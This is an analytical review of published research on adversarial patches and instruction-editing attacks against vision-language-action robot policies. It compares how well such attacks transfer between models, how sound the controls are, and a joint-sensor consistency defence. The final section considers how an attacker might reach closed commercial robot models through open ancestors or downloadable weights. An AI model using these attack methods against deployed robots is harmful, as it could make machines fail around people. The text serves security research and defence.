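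The victims included OpenVLA-OFT in two forms, a single model trained on all four LIBERO suites and a set of four models, each tuned for one suite. The surrogate was the copy of OpenVLA tuned for the Long suite. The researchers ran each victim 100 times per suite.

The new method cut the success rate from 98.25% to 5.75% for the single model and from 97% to 43.5% for the set of four. The best of the older patches cut it only to 41.25% and 60.75%.

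The second average depends heavily on the Long suite. With the new patch, the four separately tuned models succeeded in 66% of runs on Spatial, 43% on Object, 62% on Goal and 3% on Long. Four of the six older patches also reduced success on Long to 3% or 4%. Without Long, average success was 57% with the new patch and about 80% with the best older one.

The surrogate had also been trained on the Long tasks, so it shared more with the Long victim than with the other three, which may have helped the attack there. This can't be a general rule, though, because the single model trained on everything failed almost equally on all four suites.

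The paper's "physical" results also come from the LIBERO simulator, but they use patches built on the original OpenVLA with real images from BridgeData V2. These patches left the single model at 40.25% and the set of four at 61.5%, so the attack still transferred but was much weaker when the surrogate had not been trained on LIBERO.

The patch's effect also depends on its size. On the set of four, success was 79.75% with a real-image patch covering 3% of the picture, 61.5% with one covering 5%, and 20.75% with one covering 10%. A larger patch gives an attacker more pixels to control but also hides more of the table. Separating these effects would require testing a random patch of each size.

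*When Robots Obey the Patch* reports random-noise results only for white-box attacks on OpenVLA, not for either form of OpenVLA-OFT. The older patches can serve as a rough substitute, since the comparison followed the original protocol and kept patches away from the objects. The weakest of the older real-image patches left the set of four at 90.25% success. Unless random noise does more harm than a pattern computed to do harm, the mere presence of a patch probably lowered success by no more than about seven points. The fall to 61.5% is much larger, and the single model's fall from 98.25% to 5.75% is too large for ordinary obstruction to plausibly explain.

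### From OpenVLA to π0 and π0.5

The same method was far less effective against π0, which has a different ancestor model and action head. π0's success rate fell from 92% to 86% with the patch made from simulated images, and to 83.5% with the patch made from real images (again tested in simulation). The best older patches lowered it to 88.5% and 89%.

A six-point loss is small enough for chance to matter. Each rate comes from 400 runs, and if the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between 92% and 86% is about 2.2 points, so π0 probably did do worse with the patch in view. But with one of the older patches its rate was 93.5%, slightly higher than with no patch, which shows that these rates also vary by chance.

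The table for π0 has no random-patch row either. The six older patches from simulated images left an average of 90.25%, and the new one did about four points more damage. That difference may be the best available estimate of what the new design achieved on π0, but it doesn't measure the patch-specific effect, because the older patches were adversarial too.

Pang and colleagues ran the missing control on the related policy π0.5. Most of their study concerns patches built on ancestor models, but for comparison they also tested UADA patches built on OpenVLA. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs without a patch and 94.6% with random noise. The UADA patch from LIBERO images reduced this to 87.7%, and the one from BridgeData images to 82.9%. The patch-specific effects are therefore

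94.6 − 87.7 = 6.9 points (simulated images)

94.6 − 82.9 = 11.7 points (real images)

With 500 runs per suite, chance is unlikely to explain either. The patch from simulated images lowered success most on the Long suite, where success was 89.0% with noise and 71.6% with the patch. On the other three suites, it lowered success by two to five points.

Attacks do transfer from OpenVLA to π0.5, but weakly. The real-image patch was the stronger one on π0.5, which is odd because it was much the weaker one on OpenVLA-OFT. It was also stronger on π0, but only by 2.5 points, which is about one standard error. A patch built without any pictures from the victim's environment was no less effective against these two policies than one built with them.

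### An average that no victim matches

Fu and colleagues report a higher transfer rate for VLA-Hijack, their May 2026 attack. Its patch imitates a robot arm and also weakens the visual features of the real arm. They built the patch on the copy of OpenVLA tuned for the Spatial suite and tested it on eleven other policies: the remaining three copies of OpenVLA, four versions of UniVLA and four of CronusVLA. CronusVLA adapts a single-image policy to use several successive images and output continuous movements.

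The average failure rate over the eleven victims was 61.64%, well above the 37.53% that UADA achieved on the same victims. Grouping the victims by family shows where the figure comes from:

(3 × 99.87 + 4 × 73.55 + 4 × 21.05) / 11 = 61.64

The OpenVLA copies failed almost every time, UniVLA about three-quarters of the time and CronusVLA about a fifth of the time. Six of the eleven victims failed in more than 80% of runs and the other five in less than 30%, so none was close to the average. One of those five was the UniVLA version tuned for the Goal suite, which failed in 25.2% of runs, while the version tuned for the Object suite failed in every run.

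An average over victims also depends on which ones the researchers include. A reader interested only in unfamiliar policies might leave out the OpenVLA copies, which would make Fu and colleagues' average 47.3%. With only CronusVLA, it would be 21.1%. Each average is correct for the policies it covers, but an attacker facing an unknown robot would want to know which group it resembled, and she couldn't learn that from an average.

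After subtracting the failures caused by random noise, the attack worked about equally well on OpenVLA and UniVLA. With noise, the OpenVLA copies failed in 33.5% of runs, UniVLA in 6.9% and CronusVLA in 9.6%. Subtracting these rates leaves a patch-specific effect of about 66 percentage points for OpenVLA, 67 for UniVLA and 11.5 for CronusVLA.

That equality is misleading, because OpenVLA had fewer successes to lose. A fairer comparison asks what share of the runs that succeed with a random patch the attack prevents:

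share prevented = (success with random patch − success with adversarial patch) / success with random patch

The attack cut successes by 99.8% for the OpenVLA copies, 72% for UniVLA and 13% for CronusVLA.

For two of the CronusVLA versions, the evidence that the attack transfers is weak. The version tuned for Long failed in 17.8% of runs with the patch and 14.2% with noise, a difference that could be due to chance even with 500 runs of each. The version tuned for Object failed in 12.4% with the patch and 7.6% with noise, which is slightly stronger evidence. The versions tuned for Spatial and Goal lost clearly more, 16 and 21 points.

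VLA-Hijack's improvement over UADA is almost entirely on UniVLA, where the failure rate rose from 18% to 74%. On CronusVLA it rose from 13% to 21%, and UADA already made the OpenVLA copies fail in 96% of runs. The UniVLA result is a real advance because UniVLA and OpenVLA represent movements differently. However, both descend from Prismatic-7B, so VLA-Hijack did best where surrogate and victim shared an ancestor.

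### Real images and a reversed surrogate

Fu and colleagues also built a patch on the original OpenVLA from BridgeData images and tested it on the unfamiliar images in LIBERO, where it caused an average failure rate of 63.68%. This average covers twelve victims instead of the earlier eleven, and the added one, the OpenVLA copy for Spatial, failed every time. Over the original eleven, the average was 60.4%, slightly lower than before. The result is still impressive, because most of the older patches lost nearly all their effect in the same test.

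Published results differ on how badly the older patches do there. Wang and colleagues reported that their strongest UADA patch from real images made all four OpenVLA copies fail in every run. When Fu and colleagues reran that attack, the same four copies failed in only 28% to 49% of runs, barely more than with random noise. Their rerun with simulated images had worked almost as well as the original, so they had not simply misunderstood the method. The gap could come from a difference in the data, the placement of the patch or the code, but the published results don't show which.

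The size of VLA-Hijack's claimed lead over UADA depends on the disputed rerun. UADA averaged 18.7% over the twelve victims, 45 points behind VLA-Hijack. Replacing the four disputed figures with the original 100% would raise UADA's average to about 40% and nearly halve the gap. VLA-Hijack would still be ahead, because UADA had little effect on UniVLA or CronusVLA in either test.

Swapping the roles of surrogate and victim gave similar results. Fu and colleagues built four patches on the four versions of UniVLA and tested each on the other families. The OpenVLA copies failed in 78% to 96% of runs on average, depending on the patch, and CronusVLA failed in 14% to 19%. So patches transfer between OpenVLA and UniVLA in both directions, but transfer poorly from either to CronusVLA.

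These tests also show that a model's similarity to the surrogate doesn't fully determine how often the attack makes it fail. The patch built on the Goal version of UniVLA made that model fail in 63.8% of runs, but it made the Object version of UniVLA fail in 100% and the Object version of OpenVLA fail in 92.6%.

A victim model may therefore be fragile or robust for reasons unrelated to its similarity to the surrogate, which makes CronusVLA's low failure rates hard to interpret. CronusVLA may differ too much from the surrogates for the patches to transfer, or it may resist this kind of patch in general. To tell which, someone would have to compute a VLA-Hijack patch on CronusVLA itself. If that white-box patch succeeded, CronusVLA would be vulnerable, and poor transfer would explain the low failure rates.

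### Edited instructions

Attackers can also tamper with the instructions a robot receives. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions so that a robot would fail. The model can change letters, replace words or add a clause, within a limit on the amount of change. During training, which used reinforcement learning, it tried edits and became more likely to repeat the kinds that made the robot fail.

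Wu and colleagues trained the attacker only against π0.5, on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite. They then tested it on the three remaining tasks in each suite, against π0.5 and five other open policies.

| Victim | Clean success (%) | Success with edited instructions (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (used in training) | 96.7 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
| π0 | 91.7 | 65.0 | 26.7 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 15.0 |
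| X-VLA | 86.7 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |

The average drop of 20.6 points in Wu and colleagues' abstract includes π0.5, the policy the attacker trained against. The average drop for the other five policies was 21.3 points, so the attacker did no worse on them than on π0.5. This is very different from the pattern for patches.

Whether this counts as attack transfer depends on what information the attacker has when it writes each edit. It never had access to any victim's weights, and Wu and colleagues did not retrain it for the other five victims. But they define its input to include "optional rollout feedback", meaning information from running the victim, and they do not make clear whether it received this feedback from each new policy in the tests. They also count its edits per episode and average them over victims, so it seems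 to have written new edits for each victim.

SABER is therefore evidence of method transfer. The trained attacker stayed the same, but the edited sentence, which is the finished attack, could differ between victims. If the attacker used no feedback, the result is close to attack transfer in practice, because the victim could not have influenced the sentence. Giving the other policies the exact sentences written for π0.5 would settle whether the attack itself transfers.

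The edits seem to depend little on the particular policy. An ordinary GPT-5 mini with the same editing tools and no training on robots lowered success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker. That difference is little more than one run in sixty. Training mainly made the edits smaller and harder to notice.

The drop in success also varied widely by suite. Averaged over all six policies, it was 48.9 points on Goal, 15.5 on Long, and 8.9 on both Spatial and Object. Wu and colleagues suggest that suites requiring more planning are more vulnerable. A simpler explanation seems more likely for Goal, where every task has the same objects in the same layout, so the policy has to read the instruction to know what to do. In the other suites, a policy that has memorised the scenes may be able to identify the task without the instruction.

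Some of the recorded failures may be cases where the robot obeyed the edited instruction, because the attacker is allowed to replace words and swap attributes. If an edited instruction asks for the plate instead of the bowl, a robot that moves the plate has done what it was told, but the simulator still checks the original task and records a failure. This scoring would make a policy that followed instructions perfectly look vulnerable and one that ignored them look safe. Rewordings that keep the meaning, with edits of the same size, would be a fair control, as a random patch is for a patch attack.

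The tests are also small, with 60 runs per victim and 15 per suite. Most of the drops are too large to be due to chance, but the differences between victims could be, so the table doesn't show that π0 is more vulnerable than GR00T-N1.5.

Two other versions of the attacker had different aims. One made the policies take about 55% more steps, and the other increased constraint violations, such as collisions and excessive force, by about a third. The increase in violations is hard to interpret because the policies already averaged 618 violations per episode without any attack. Episodes lasted about 184 steps, so that is more than three violations per step, and many of them were probably harmless.

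### The results together

The table below gives success rates in percent. Patch results come first, ordered roughly by how similar the victim is to the policy the patch was built on, with the most similar at the top. Results for edited instructions follow. Where a study tested several patches, each figure is for the patch that did the most damage on average. The real-image patches were made with the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2. All tests were in simulation.

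| Study | Surrogate | Victim | Clean | Random patch | Attacked (simulated images) | Attacked (real images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA for Spatial, Object and Goal | 84.1 | 78.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA for Object, Goal and Long | 71.3 | 66.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | not reported | 5.75 | 40.25 |
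| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97 | not reported | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA | UniVLA | 94.95 | 93.15 | 26.45 | 26.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA | CronusVLA | 91.75 | 90.45 | 78.95 | 82.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | OpenVLA | π0.5 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | OpenVLA | π0 | 92 | not reported | 86 | 83.5 |
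| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | LLaRA | 72.8 | not reported | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | π0.5 | Five other policies | 93.3 | not applicable | 72.0 (edited instructions) | not applicable |

Attacks generally transfer less well to models that are less closely related to the one they were built on, but the order is not strict. UniVLA had a lower success rate under the same VLA-Hijack patch than the four OpenVLA-OFT models had under the patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, even though OpenVLA-OFT is more closely related to OpenVLA. Because the patches were different, this comparison can't show which model is more robust. None of these studies tested one patch on every victim model in the table.

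All the victims are open policies, so none of the rows measures transfer to a closed model. The tests are also less like an attack on a commercial robot than the model names suggest. Except for LLaRA, every policy attacked with a patch ran in LIBERO, with the same simulated arm and tasks that the tuned copies of OpenVLA had learned. A patch built on one of those copies therefore has the advantage of a familiar scene, even when the victim is π0.

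Real-image patches remove part of that advantage, but the victim is still a single arm at a table. Switching to a two-armed robot or a humanoid with a head-mounted camera would change the body, the viewpoint and the tasks as well as the model. The LLaRA test changed both the model and the simulator, so its weak result can't show how much each contributed.

Nearly all the patches were also computed on OpenVLA, or on UniVLA in the reversed test. None of these studies computed a patch on π0 and tested it on its close relative π0.5. That test would help show whether patches transfer between close relatives outside the OpenVLA family. If the patch failed, the near-total transfer between copies of OpenVLA might be peculiar to that policy, and a poor guide to what an attacker could do with an open relative of a commercial model.

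## Why does an attack carry over to some policies and not to others?

Patches transfer best between policies that compute similar numbers from the same picture, and policies with a common ancestor often do. But patches built on OpenVLA rarely make CronusVLA fail, even though the two are probably close relatives. A failed transfer is also weak evidence that a policy is robust. π0 and π0.5 lose little performance to patches built on OpenVLA, but they fail almost every time when researchers compute a patch with direct access to the policy they are attacking.

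### Similar numbers for the same picture

*When Robots Obey the Patch* explains transfer through features, the lists of numbers that a model's vision encoder and projector compute from a picture. Suppose researchers show the same pictures to a surrogate and a victim and record both sets of features. The paper assumes that one fixed linear map roughly converts the surrogate's features into the victim's:

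f_v(x) = f_s(x) · A + e(x)

Here x is a picture, f_s(x) and f_v(x) are the surrogate's and the victim's features, A is a fixed table of weights, and e(x) is the part of the victim's features that the map gets wrong. The paper also assumes that adding a patch changes this error by at most ε.

Let x′ be the same picture with the patch in it. Subtracting the equation for x from the equation for x′ gives

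Δ_v = Δ_s · A + (e(x′) − e(x))

where Δ_s is how far the patch moves the surrogate's features and Δ_v is how far it moves the victim's. The map A stretches some directions and shrinks others. Its smallest singular value, σ, is the factor for the direction it shrinks most, so Δ_s · A has a length of at least σ × |Δ_s|. The change in the error can cancel at most ε of that length. Therefore

|Δ_v| ≥ σ × |Δ_s| − ε

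If this bound is well above zero, an attack that moves the surrogate's features must also move the victim's, even if the attacker has never seen the victim. The bound gives no information when σ × |Δ_s| is no larger than ε, because a length can't be negative. Suppose a patch moves the surrogate's features by 10 units and ε is 2. If σ is 0.5, the victim's features must move by at least 3 units, but if σ is 0.1, the bound is −1 and they might not move at all.

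The bound also guarantees nothing for any patch if A maps even one direction to zero, because σ is then zero. This must happen when the victim has fewer features than the surrogate. The paper's version assumes they have the same number, which is true of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. But OpenVLA's language model takes 4,096 numbers for each square of the image and π0's takes 2,048, so the guarantee doesn't cover π0, the victim on which the paper's patch had the least effect.

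The guaranteed effect shrinks further because the attack maximises the sum of the absolute changes in the features, while the bound above applies to the length of the vector of changes. Converting between the two measures divides σ by the square root of the number of features, so with 4,096 features the guaranteed effect is 64 times smaller.

The paper supports its assumption with two measurements. A linear map fitted from the surrogate's features to a victim's accounts for about 65% of the variation in the victim's features (R² of about 0.65). The researchers also looked for pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the features rise and fall together from picture to picture. The best-matched pairs had correlations close to one.

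The bound depends on worst cases, which neither measurement captures. R² is an average, but ε has to cover the largest change in the error. The near-perfect correlations describe the best-matched directions, but σ describes the worst one. The informal argument is stronger than the theorem, because a patch that moves the features along well-matched directions will also move the victim's features, even if other directions match poorly. This would explain why the patch worked so well on OpenVLA-OFT.

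*TAPDreamer* (2026) presents an extreme case of shared features. Its victims are world-action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do. A single patch, computed using only a public visual encoder and no access to the victims' movements or predictions, disrupted several of these models. If a victim contains exactly the encoder the attacker used, A changes nothing, ε is zero, and the victim's features move exactly as far as the surrogate's.

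An attack can shift a model's features without changing what the model does. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) shows this for AI agents that operate websites. An image built to make one model choose the attacker's option also worked on a newer version of that model 88.3% of the time, but on other model families only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time. The image still made the attacker's command more likely in every model tested, though usually by too little to change the agent's choice. These percentages don't apply to robots, because making an agent choose one particular option is harder than making a robot fail. But a small disturbance could likewise be too weak to make a robot fail.

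### Patches built on the ancestor alone

Two models built from the same vision-language model are likely to have similar features. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues tested how much of that model's weakness a policy inherits. They computed patches on Prismatic-7B, the public model from which OpenVLA and UniVLA were built, and pasted them into the two policies' camera images in LIBERO.

Their strongest patch pushes the numbers that leave the projector away from their normal values across the whole picture, including the parts the patch doesn't cover. It also weakens the model's representation of the objects in the instruction. To measure this, the researchers compared the numbers for each square of the picture, partway through the language model, with the model's own numbers for words such as "bowl". A close match suggests the square represents a bowl, and the patch reduces that match.

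OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.75% without a patch to 33.2% with this one. A patch of random noise already lowered it to 48.98%, so the fall has two parts:

68.75 − 48.98 = 19.77 points with random noise

48.98 − 33.2 = 15.78 further points with the computed pattern

19.77 / (19.77 + 15.78) ≈ 56%

More than half of the fall would therefore happen without an attack. The remaining 15.78 points are the patch-specific effect, which is far too large to be due to chance over 2,000 runs.

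UniVLA's success rate was 67.55% with random noise and 45.95% with the computed patch, a relative drop of 32%. OpenVLA's success rate also fell by 32% relative to its rate with noise. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if both policies inherited the same weakness, even though they represent movements differently.

The attack's strength doesn't seem to depend much on whether a task requires locating an object precisely, although Pang and colleagues report that it is strongest on such tasks. They cite its patch-specific effect on OpenVLA, which was 27.2 points in the Spatial suite and only 8.3 in the Long suite. But OpenVLA succeeded in just 21.5% of Long runs with random noise, so it had few successes left to lose. The patch prevented 41% of the successes seen with random noise on Spatial and 39% on Long. On UniVLA, the effect was slightly larger on Long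 than on Spatial even in points (30.6 against 29.6).

If ancestry matters, a patch built on an unrelated vision-language model should harm OpenVLA less than one built on a related model. Pang and colleagues compared two other surrogates: LLaVA-1.5, which has the same kind of language model as OpenVLA but a different vision encoder, and PaliGemma, the ancestor of π0.5.

| Patch built on | In common with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success (%) | Patch-specific effect (points) |
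|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random noise) | | 48.98 | |
| Prismatic-7B | direct ancestor | 33.20 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 2 language model | 43.78 | 5.2 |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP, one of two vision encoders | 48.73 | 0.3 |

The model that OpenVLA was built from was three times as effective a surrogate as LLaVA-1.5, and PaliGemma was no better than noise. Pang and colleagues conclude that sharing a language model isn't enough for strong transfer. PaliGemma's result suggests that sharing one type of encoder isn't enough either, because it also uses SigLIP, which supplies half of OpenVLA's visual information. Developers continue to train these components after combining them, so the SigLIP encoders in two models can produce different outputs for the same image.

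An attack computed on OpenVLA's ancestor still only partly carries over to OpenVLA. The ancestor's patch left a third of runs successful, whereas Wang and colleagues' strongest patches, computed on OpenVLA itself, made it fail in every run. The two studies placed their patches differently, so the attacker's lack of access to OpenVLA may not explain the whole difference.

The ancestor's patch also changes individual movements only slightly. Pang and colleagues found that their patch shifted OpenVLA's movements on the Spatial suite by an average of about 12% more than random noise did. Yet the success rate was 39.0% with their patch and 66.2% with noise. Slight errors can add up over dozens of movements and leave the arm far from the bowl.

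### When the true ancestor does not help

The same method had almost no effect on π0.5. Pang and colleagues built patches on PaliGemma, one for each of the two cameras, and π0.5 still succeeded in 93.6% of runs, compared with 94.6% with random noise. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance. A patch that only weakened the representation of objects was slightly more effective, lowering success to 92.2%, mostly because success on the Long suite fell from 89.0% to 82.0%.

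The UADA patches built on OpenVLA, an unrelated policy, did more damage than those built on PaliGemma, reducing π0.5's success to as little as 82.9%. If ancestry mattered most, the PaliGemma patches should have done more damage. The methods differ, so this is not a clean comparison of surrogates, but OpenVLA and π0.5 were both trained on robot data, while PaliGemma was not.

Pang and colleagues give two reasons for their result. Training π0.5 changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters, which may have moved π0.5's features away from PaliGemma's. π0.5 also produces movements by flow matching, and they argue that refining the movement over several steps smooths out the disturbance.

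The first reason is plausible but incomplete, because OpenVLA's developers also retrained their whole model, including the vision encoder, and it remained vulnerable to adversarial patches made for its ancestor, Prismatic-7B. Transfer depends on how far the features moved during training. Researchers could measure this by fitting one linear map from PaliGemma's features to π0.5's and another from Prismatic-7B's to OpenVLA's, then comparing how well they fit.

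A simpler possibility is that the PaliGemma patches were weak to begin with. They failed on OpenVLA and π0.5, and Pang and colleagues report no model on which they worked well. Testing them on PaliGemma itself, for example by asking it where the bowl is, would show whether they disrupt the model they were built on. Without this test, the failure on π0.5 could mean either that π0.5 no longer has PaliGemma's weakness or that the researchers hadn't found that weakness.

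### Breaking π0 with direct access

The smoothing explanation has a more serious problem. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) computed a patch with full access to π0 and reached an average attack success rate of 99.8% over the four LIBERO suites. The patch covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. The paper reports that the method also makes π0.5 fail essentially all the tasks it could otherwise complete.

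Their method exploits the same refinement that Pang and colleagues describe as protective. Each of π0's ten corrections depends on the camera pictures, so a patch can change it. Tae and Lee optimised their patch to make the very first correction as wrong as possible. Suppose this leaves an error E in the block of movements after one step. Even if the camera then saw a clean scene, the next correction would start from the wrong place. For a small error,

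E_next ≈ E + δ · J · E

where δ is the size of a step and J describes how the correction changes when the movements change. If J pulls nearby movements together, the error shrinks. If J pushes them apart, it grows. The refinement can therefore smooth a disturbance or amplify it, depending on what the network learned.

To measure how a disturbance develops, Tae and Lee gave π0 the patched picture at only one step and clean pictures at all the others. An early disturbance shrank at first, then grew about threefold. Pang and colleagues may be right that refinement smooths a disturbance for a while, but it doesn't always remove it. Errors from a patch optimised on π0 can persist, while those from a patch built on another model may die out.

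The study also has a good control for obstruction. Tae and Lee built patches of the same size, in the same position, to disturb other steps. Those aimed at any of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while those aimed at any of the last four caused almost no failures. So covering that part of the picture can't by itself explain the 99.8%.

The attack's success rate fell from its level when aimed at only the first step to 77.5% when aimed at the first three steps at once and 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee explain that the steps call for conflicting changes to the patch, which partly cancel. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the clearest conflict is between the first step and the last, and a patch aimed at the first three steps doesn't have to satisfy both.

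These attacks were much more damaging than Pang and colleagues' attacks on π0.5, but the two studies differed in patch placement as well as access. Tae and Lee's patch sits on the gripper, so it stays in the same place in the wrist camera's image, whereas Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random. Placement alone probably doesn't account for the gap, because Tae and Lee found that older methods did far worse than theirs with a patch of the same size.

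The low transfer rates for π0 and π0.5 therefore reflect how poorly the attacker's surrogate and method suited those policies, and don't measure how safe the policies are from an attacker who has the right weights. OpenVLA has no repeated refinement to disturb, so nobody could have built this attack on it.

### CronusVLA, an awkward relative

CronusVLA is a useful test of the ancestry explanation because it combines familiar components with a different way of choosing movements. The VLA-Hijack patch, which Fu and colleagues built on OpenVLA, made UniVLA fail in about 74% of runs but CronusVLA in only 21%.

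*Transferring Latent Motion Across Time for Multi-Frame Prediction in Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of CronusVLA. The larger is very closely related to OpenVLA. It combines a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model with SigLIP and DINOv2 vision encoders, and its developers first trained it with OpenVLA's procedure on 27 collections of robot data. The smaller version uses the same two types of encoder with a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 language model.

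The clean success rate in Fu and colleagues' tests doesn't show which version they attacked. Their average of 91.75% is higher than both rates Li and colleagues report, 86.2% for the larger version and 80.7% for the smaller one. If they attacked the larger version, its ancestry wrongly predicted strong transfer. If they attacked the smaller one, its different language model might explain part of the resistance. But VLA-Hijack mostly targets the vision encoder, and both versions have the same two types of encoder as OpenVLA.

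Li and colleagues changed several things that could matter more. In the LIBERO tests, CronusVLA used three earlier images as well as the current one. It produces movements by diffusion, as Octo does. Its developers also trained it further on about 148,000 recordings of robots, which changed the whole model, including the vision encoder.

For LIBERO, they added a component that finds similar moments in the training demonstrations and gives the policy a blend of the recorded movements as a starting suggestion. Because LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations, this could keep an arm near the right path even when the camera image is misleading, provided that the patch doesn't make the lookup retrieve the wrong moments.

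The earlier pictures are less obviously a protection, because the patch appears in them too. Li and colleagues found that CronusVLA coped better than OpenVLA when something repeatedly blocked a real robot's camera, but some of the earlier pictures in that test were unobstructed.

In these studies, whether an attack carried over matched the policy's type of action head more closely than its ancestry. Patches made on other policies had little effect on π0, π0.5 and CronusVLA, which all generate movements by refining noise. They had much more effect on OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which don't work this way. But these are only a few policies, and they differ in other ways too. π0 uses several cameras and receives the joint angles, while CronusVLA uses earlier images.

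Li and colleagues have already trained most of the models needed for a better test. For comparison with CronusVLA, they continued training the same single-picture model on the same data but kept OpenVLA's codes for movement. Attacking CronusVLA and this version with the same patch would hold the ancestor and the robot data constant. If only the version with codes failed, ancestry could not explain the difference. They also trained a version that replaces diffusion with flow matching, so the same experiment could compare the two kinds of refinement.

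### Finding the robot's own arm

Fu and colleagues' explanation is that an attack carries over because a policy must find its own arm in the picture, which is true whatever the policy's ancestry. VLA-Hijack matches the patch's features to words such as "claw" and to the actual robot's appearance so that the patch resembles an arm.

The simplest test of this idea is their plain image of a robot arm, which requires no weights. Averaged over the four suites, the failure rates were:

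| Victim | No patch (%) | Random noise (%) | Image of an arm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6 | 31.9 | 50.1 |
| UniVLA | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| CronusVLA | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The paper presents the arm as a universal point of attack, but the pasted image of an arm mainly harmed OpenVLA. It had little effect on UniVLA and harmed CronusVLA about as little as noise did. The CronusVLA result is especially hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation, because CronusVLA doesn't receive the robot's joint angles and has to get the arm's position from pictures, as OpenVLA does. One possible reason for the difference is that CronusVLA uses several pictures, in which the real arm moves and the pasted one stays still.

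VLA-Hijack was much more effective than the plain image, but this may have little to do with the arm. When Fu and colleagues left out the part that suppresses the real arm's features, transfer to UniVLA dropped almost to the level of older attacks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, from November 2026, found that this suppression causes changes inside a model across the whole image. The patch may therefore transfer because it corrupts vision broadly in models with similar features, with the loss of the arm as one of many effects.

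The defence paper also has better evidence for the self-location idea. Its researchers added an extra robot arm, which they call a phantom robot, to the picture. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to about 45%. The researchers didn't compute the phantom from either model's weights, yet it did far more damage to π0 than the patches built on OpenVLA in the earlier studies.

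The phantom result suggests that π0 relies on the picture to locate its arm even though it also receives the joint angles, but perhaps less than OpenVLA does. The test had no control with another large, unfamiliar object. A floor lamp of the same size in the same place might also cut π0's success, and then clutter would matter more than the shape of an arm.

A VLA-Hijack patch computed with access to π0 cut that policy's success rate to about 21%. Two other attacks on visual features, including the one from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, left it at 76% and 82% under the same conditions. This is method transfer, since π0 needed its own patch. The result also makes it more likely that OpenVLA and π0 share a weakness, because VLA-Hijack, which targets the robot's arm, worked on both, while the more general attacks worked well only on OpenVLA.

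The researchers also tested whether an attack could succeed without disturbing the arm's features. They recomputed UADA patches for OpenVLA with a penalty for changing those features. As they increased the penalty, the patches became about as harmless as random noise. UADA optimises only for wrong movements, so this suggests that disturbing the arm's features is an important part of how it works.

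But any strong penalty limits an attacker's options. The patch might have weakened just as much if the researchers had protected the features of the bowl or the table with an equally strict penalty. The experiment also covered only one attack on one policy in the Spatial suite.

### Checking the camera against the joints

If attacks do disturb a model's view of its own arm, a robot can check that view against sensors that measure the angle of each joint. A patch in front of the camera can't change those readings. Software can use the angles, the robot's shape and the camera's position to calculate which squares of the picture should contain the arm.

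The defence then estimates where the model's features place the arm. It compares the features of each square with typical features of the robot and of the background, and gives more weight to squares that look more like the robot. With w_k as the weight of square k and d_k as its distance from the nearest square where the arm should be, the mismatch is

D = √(Σ w_k · d_k²)

D is close to zero when the arm position indicated by the model's features matches the one given by the joints. A patch that resembles an arm on the far side of the table makes D large. The software then hides the squares that contribute most to the mismatch, a few at a time, and stops when D is small again or when it reaches a limit.

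On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, D scored at least 0.95 on average at separating attacked pictures from clean ones, for every attack tested. The phantom robot was the hardest attack to detect, and the five defences that use only pictures scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on it. A natural-looking arm has no strange texture for these defences to detect.

The defence also restored most of the lost performance. With the phantom in view, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 4% to 60% and π0's from 45% to 83%. A real WidowX arm controlled by OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with the patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

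This recovery is good news for robot makers but weak evidence about why attacks transfer, because hiding the patch would help regardless of what the patch did to the model, as long as the software could find it. The detection scores are more informative. They show that a range of attacks, including some that never targeted the arm, leave the arm's features in the wrong place.

An attacker who knew about the check could try to avoid it. The researchers built patches that also kept D low, but these lost their effect on OpenVLA as they became harder to detect. An attack on how the model sees the bowl could still get past the check, since the arm would appear in the right place. The researchers acknowledge this limit but argue that such attacks are less likely to work across tasks, because each task has different objects.

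### What this implies for closed systems

All of the attacked policies were open, so applying the results to closed ones is an inference. The most useful facts about a closed system are whether its maker built it on a public model and whether outsiders can obtain a closely related model. Outsiders can download Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and the model it was built on, PaliGemma. But they can't download any of Google's three finished models, and only the on-device one is known to come from an open model family.

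For a company that builds a product on π0.5, the downloadable weights are probably a greater exposure than Physical Intelligence having named the model's ancestor, PaliGemma. Patches from PaliGemma barely affected the policy, while Tae and Lee's method could use the π0.5 weights directly. The patch would then have to survive any further training the company had done. Patches for OpenVLA survived such training almost perfectly, but that doesn't show whether patches for π0.5 would.

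Attacking Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 through Gemma, its ancestor, is less promising than the link between them suggests. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5 had an effect of only five points, even though it shares a language model with OpenVLA. An attacker would want to know which vision encoder Google used and how much it changed in training. If Google's model, like π0, produces movements by refining noise, π0 might be a better surrogate than Gemma because an attacker could at least target the same kind of process.

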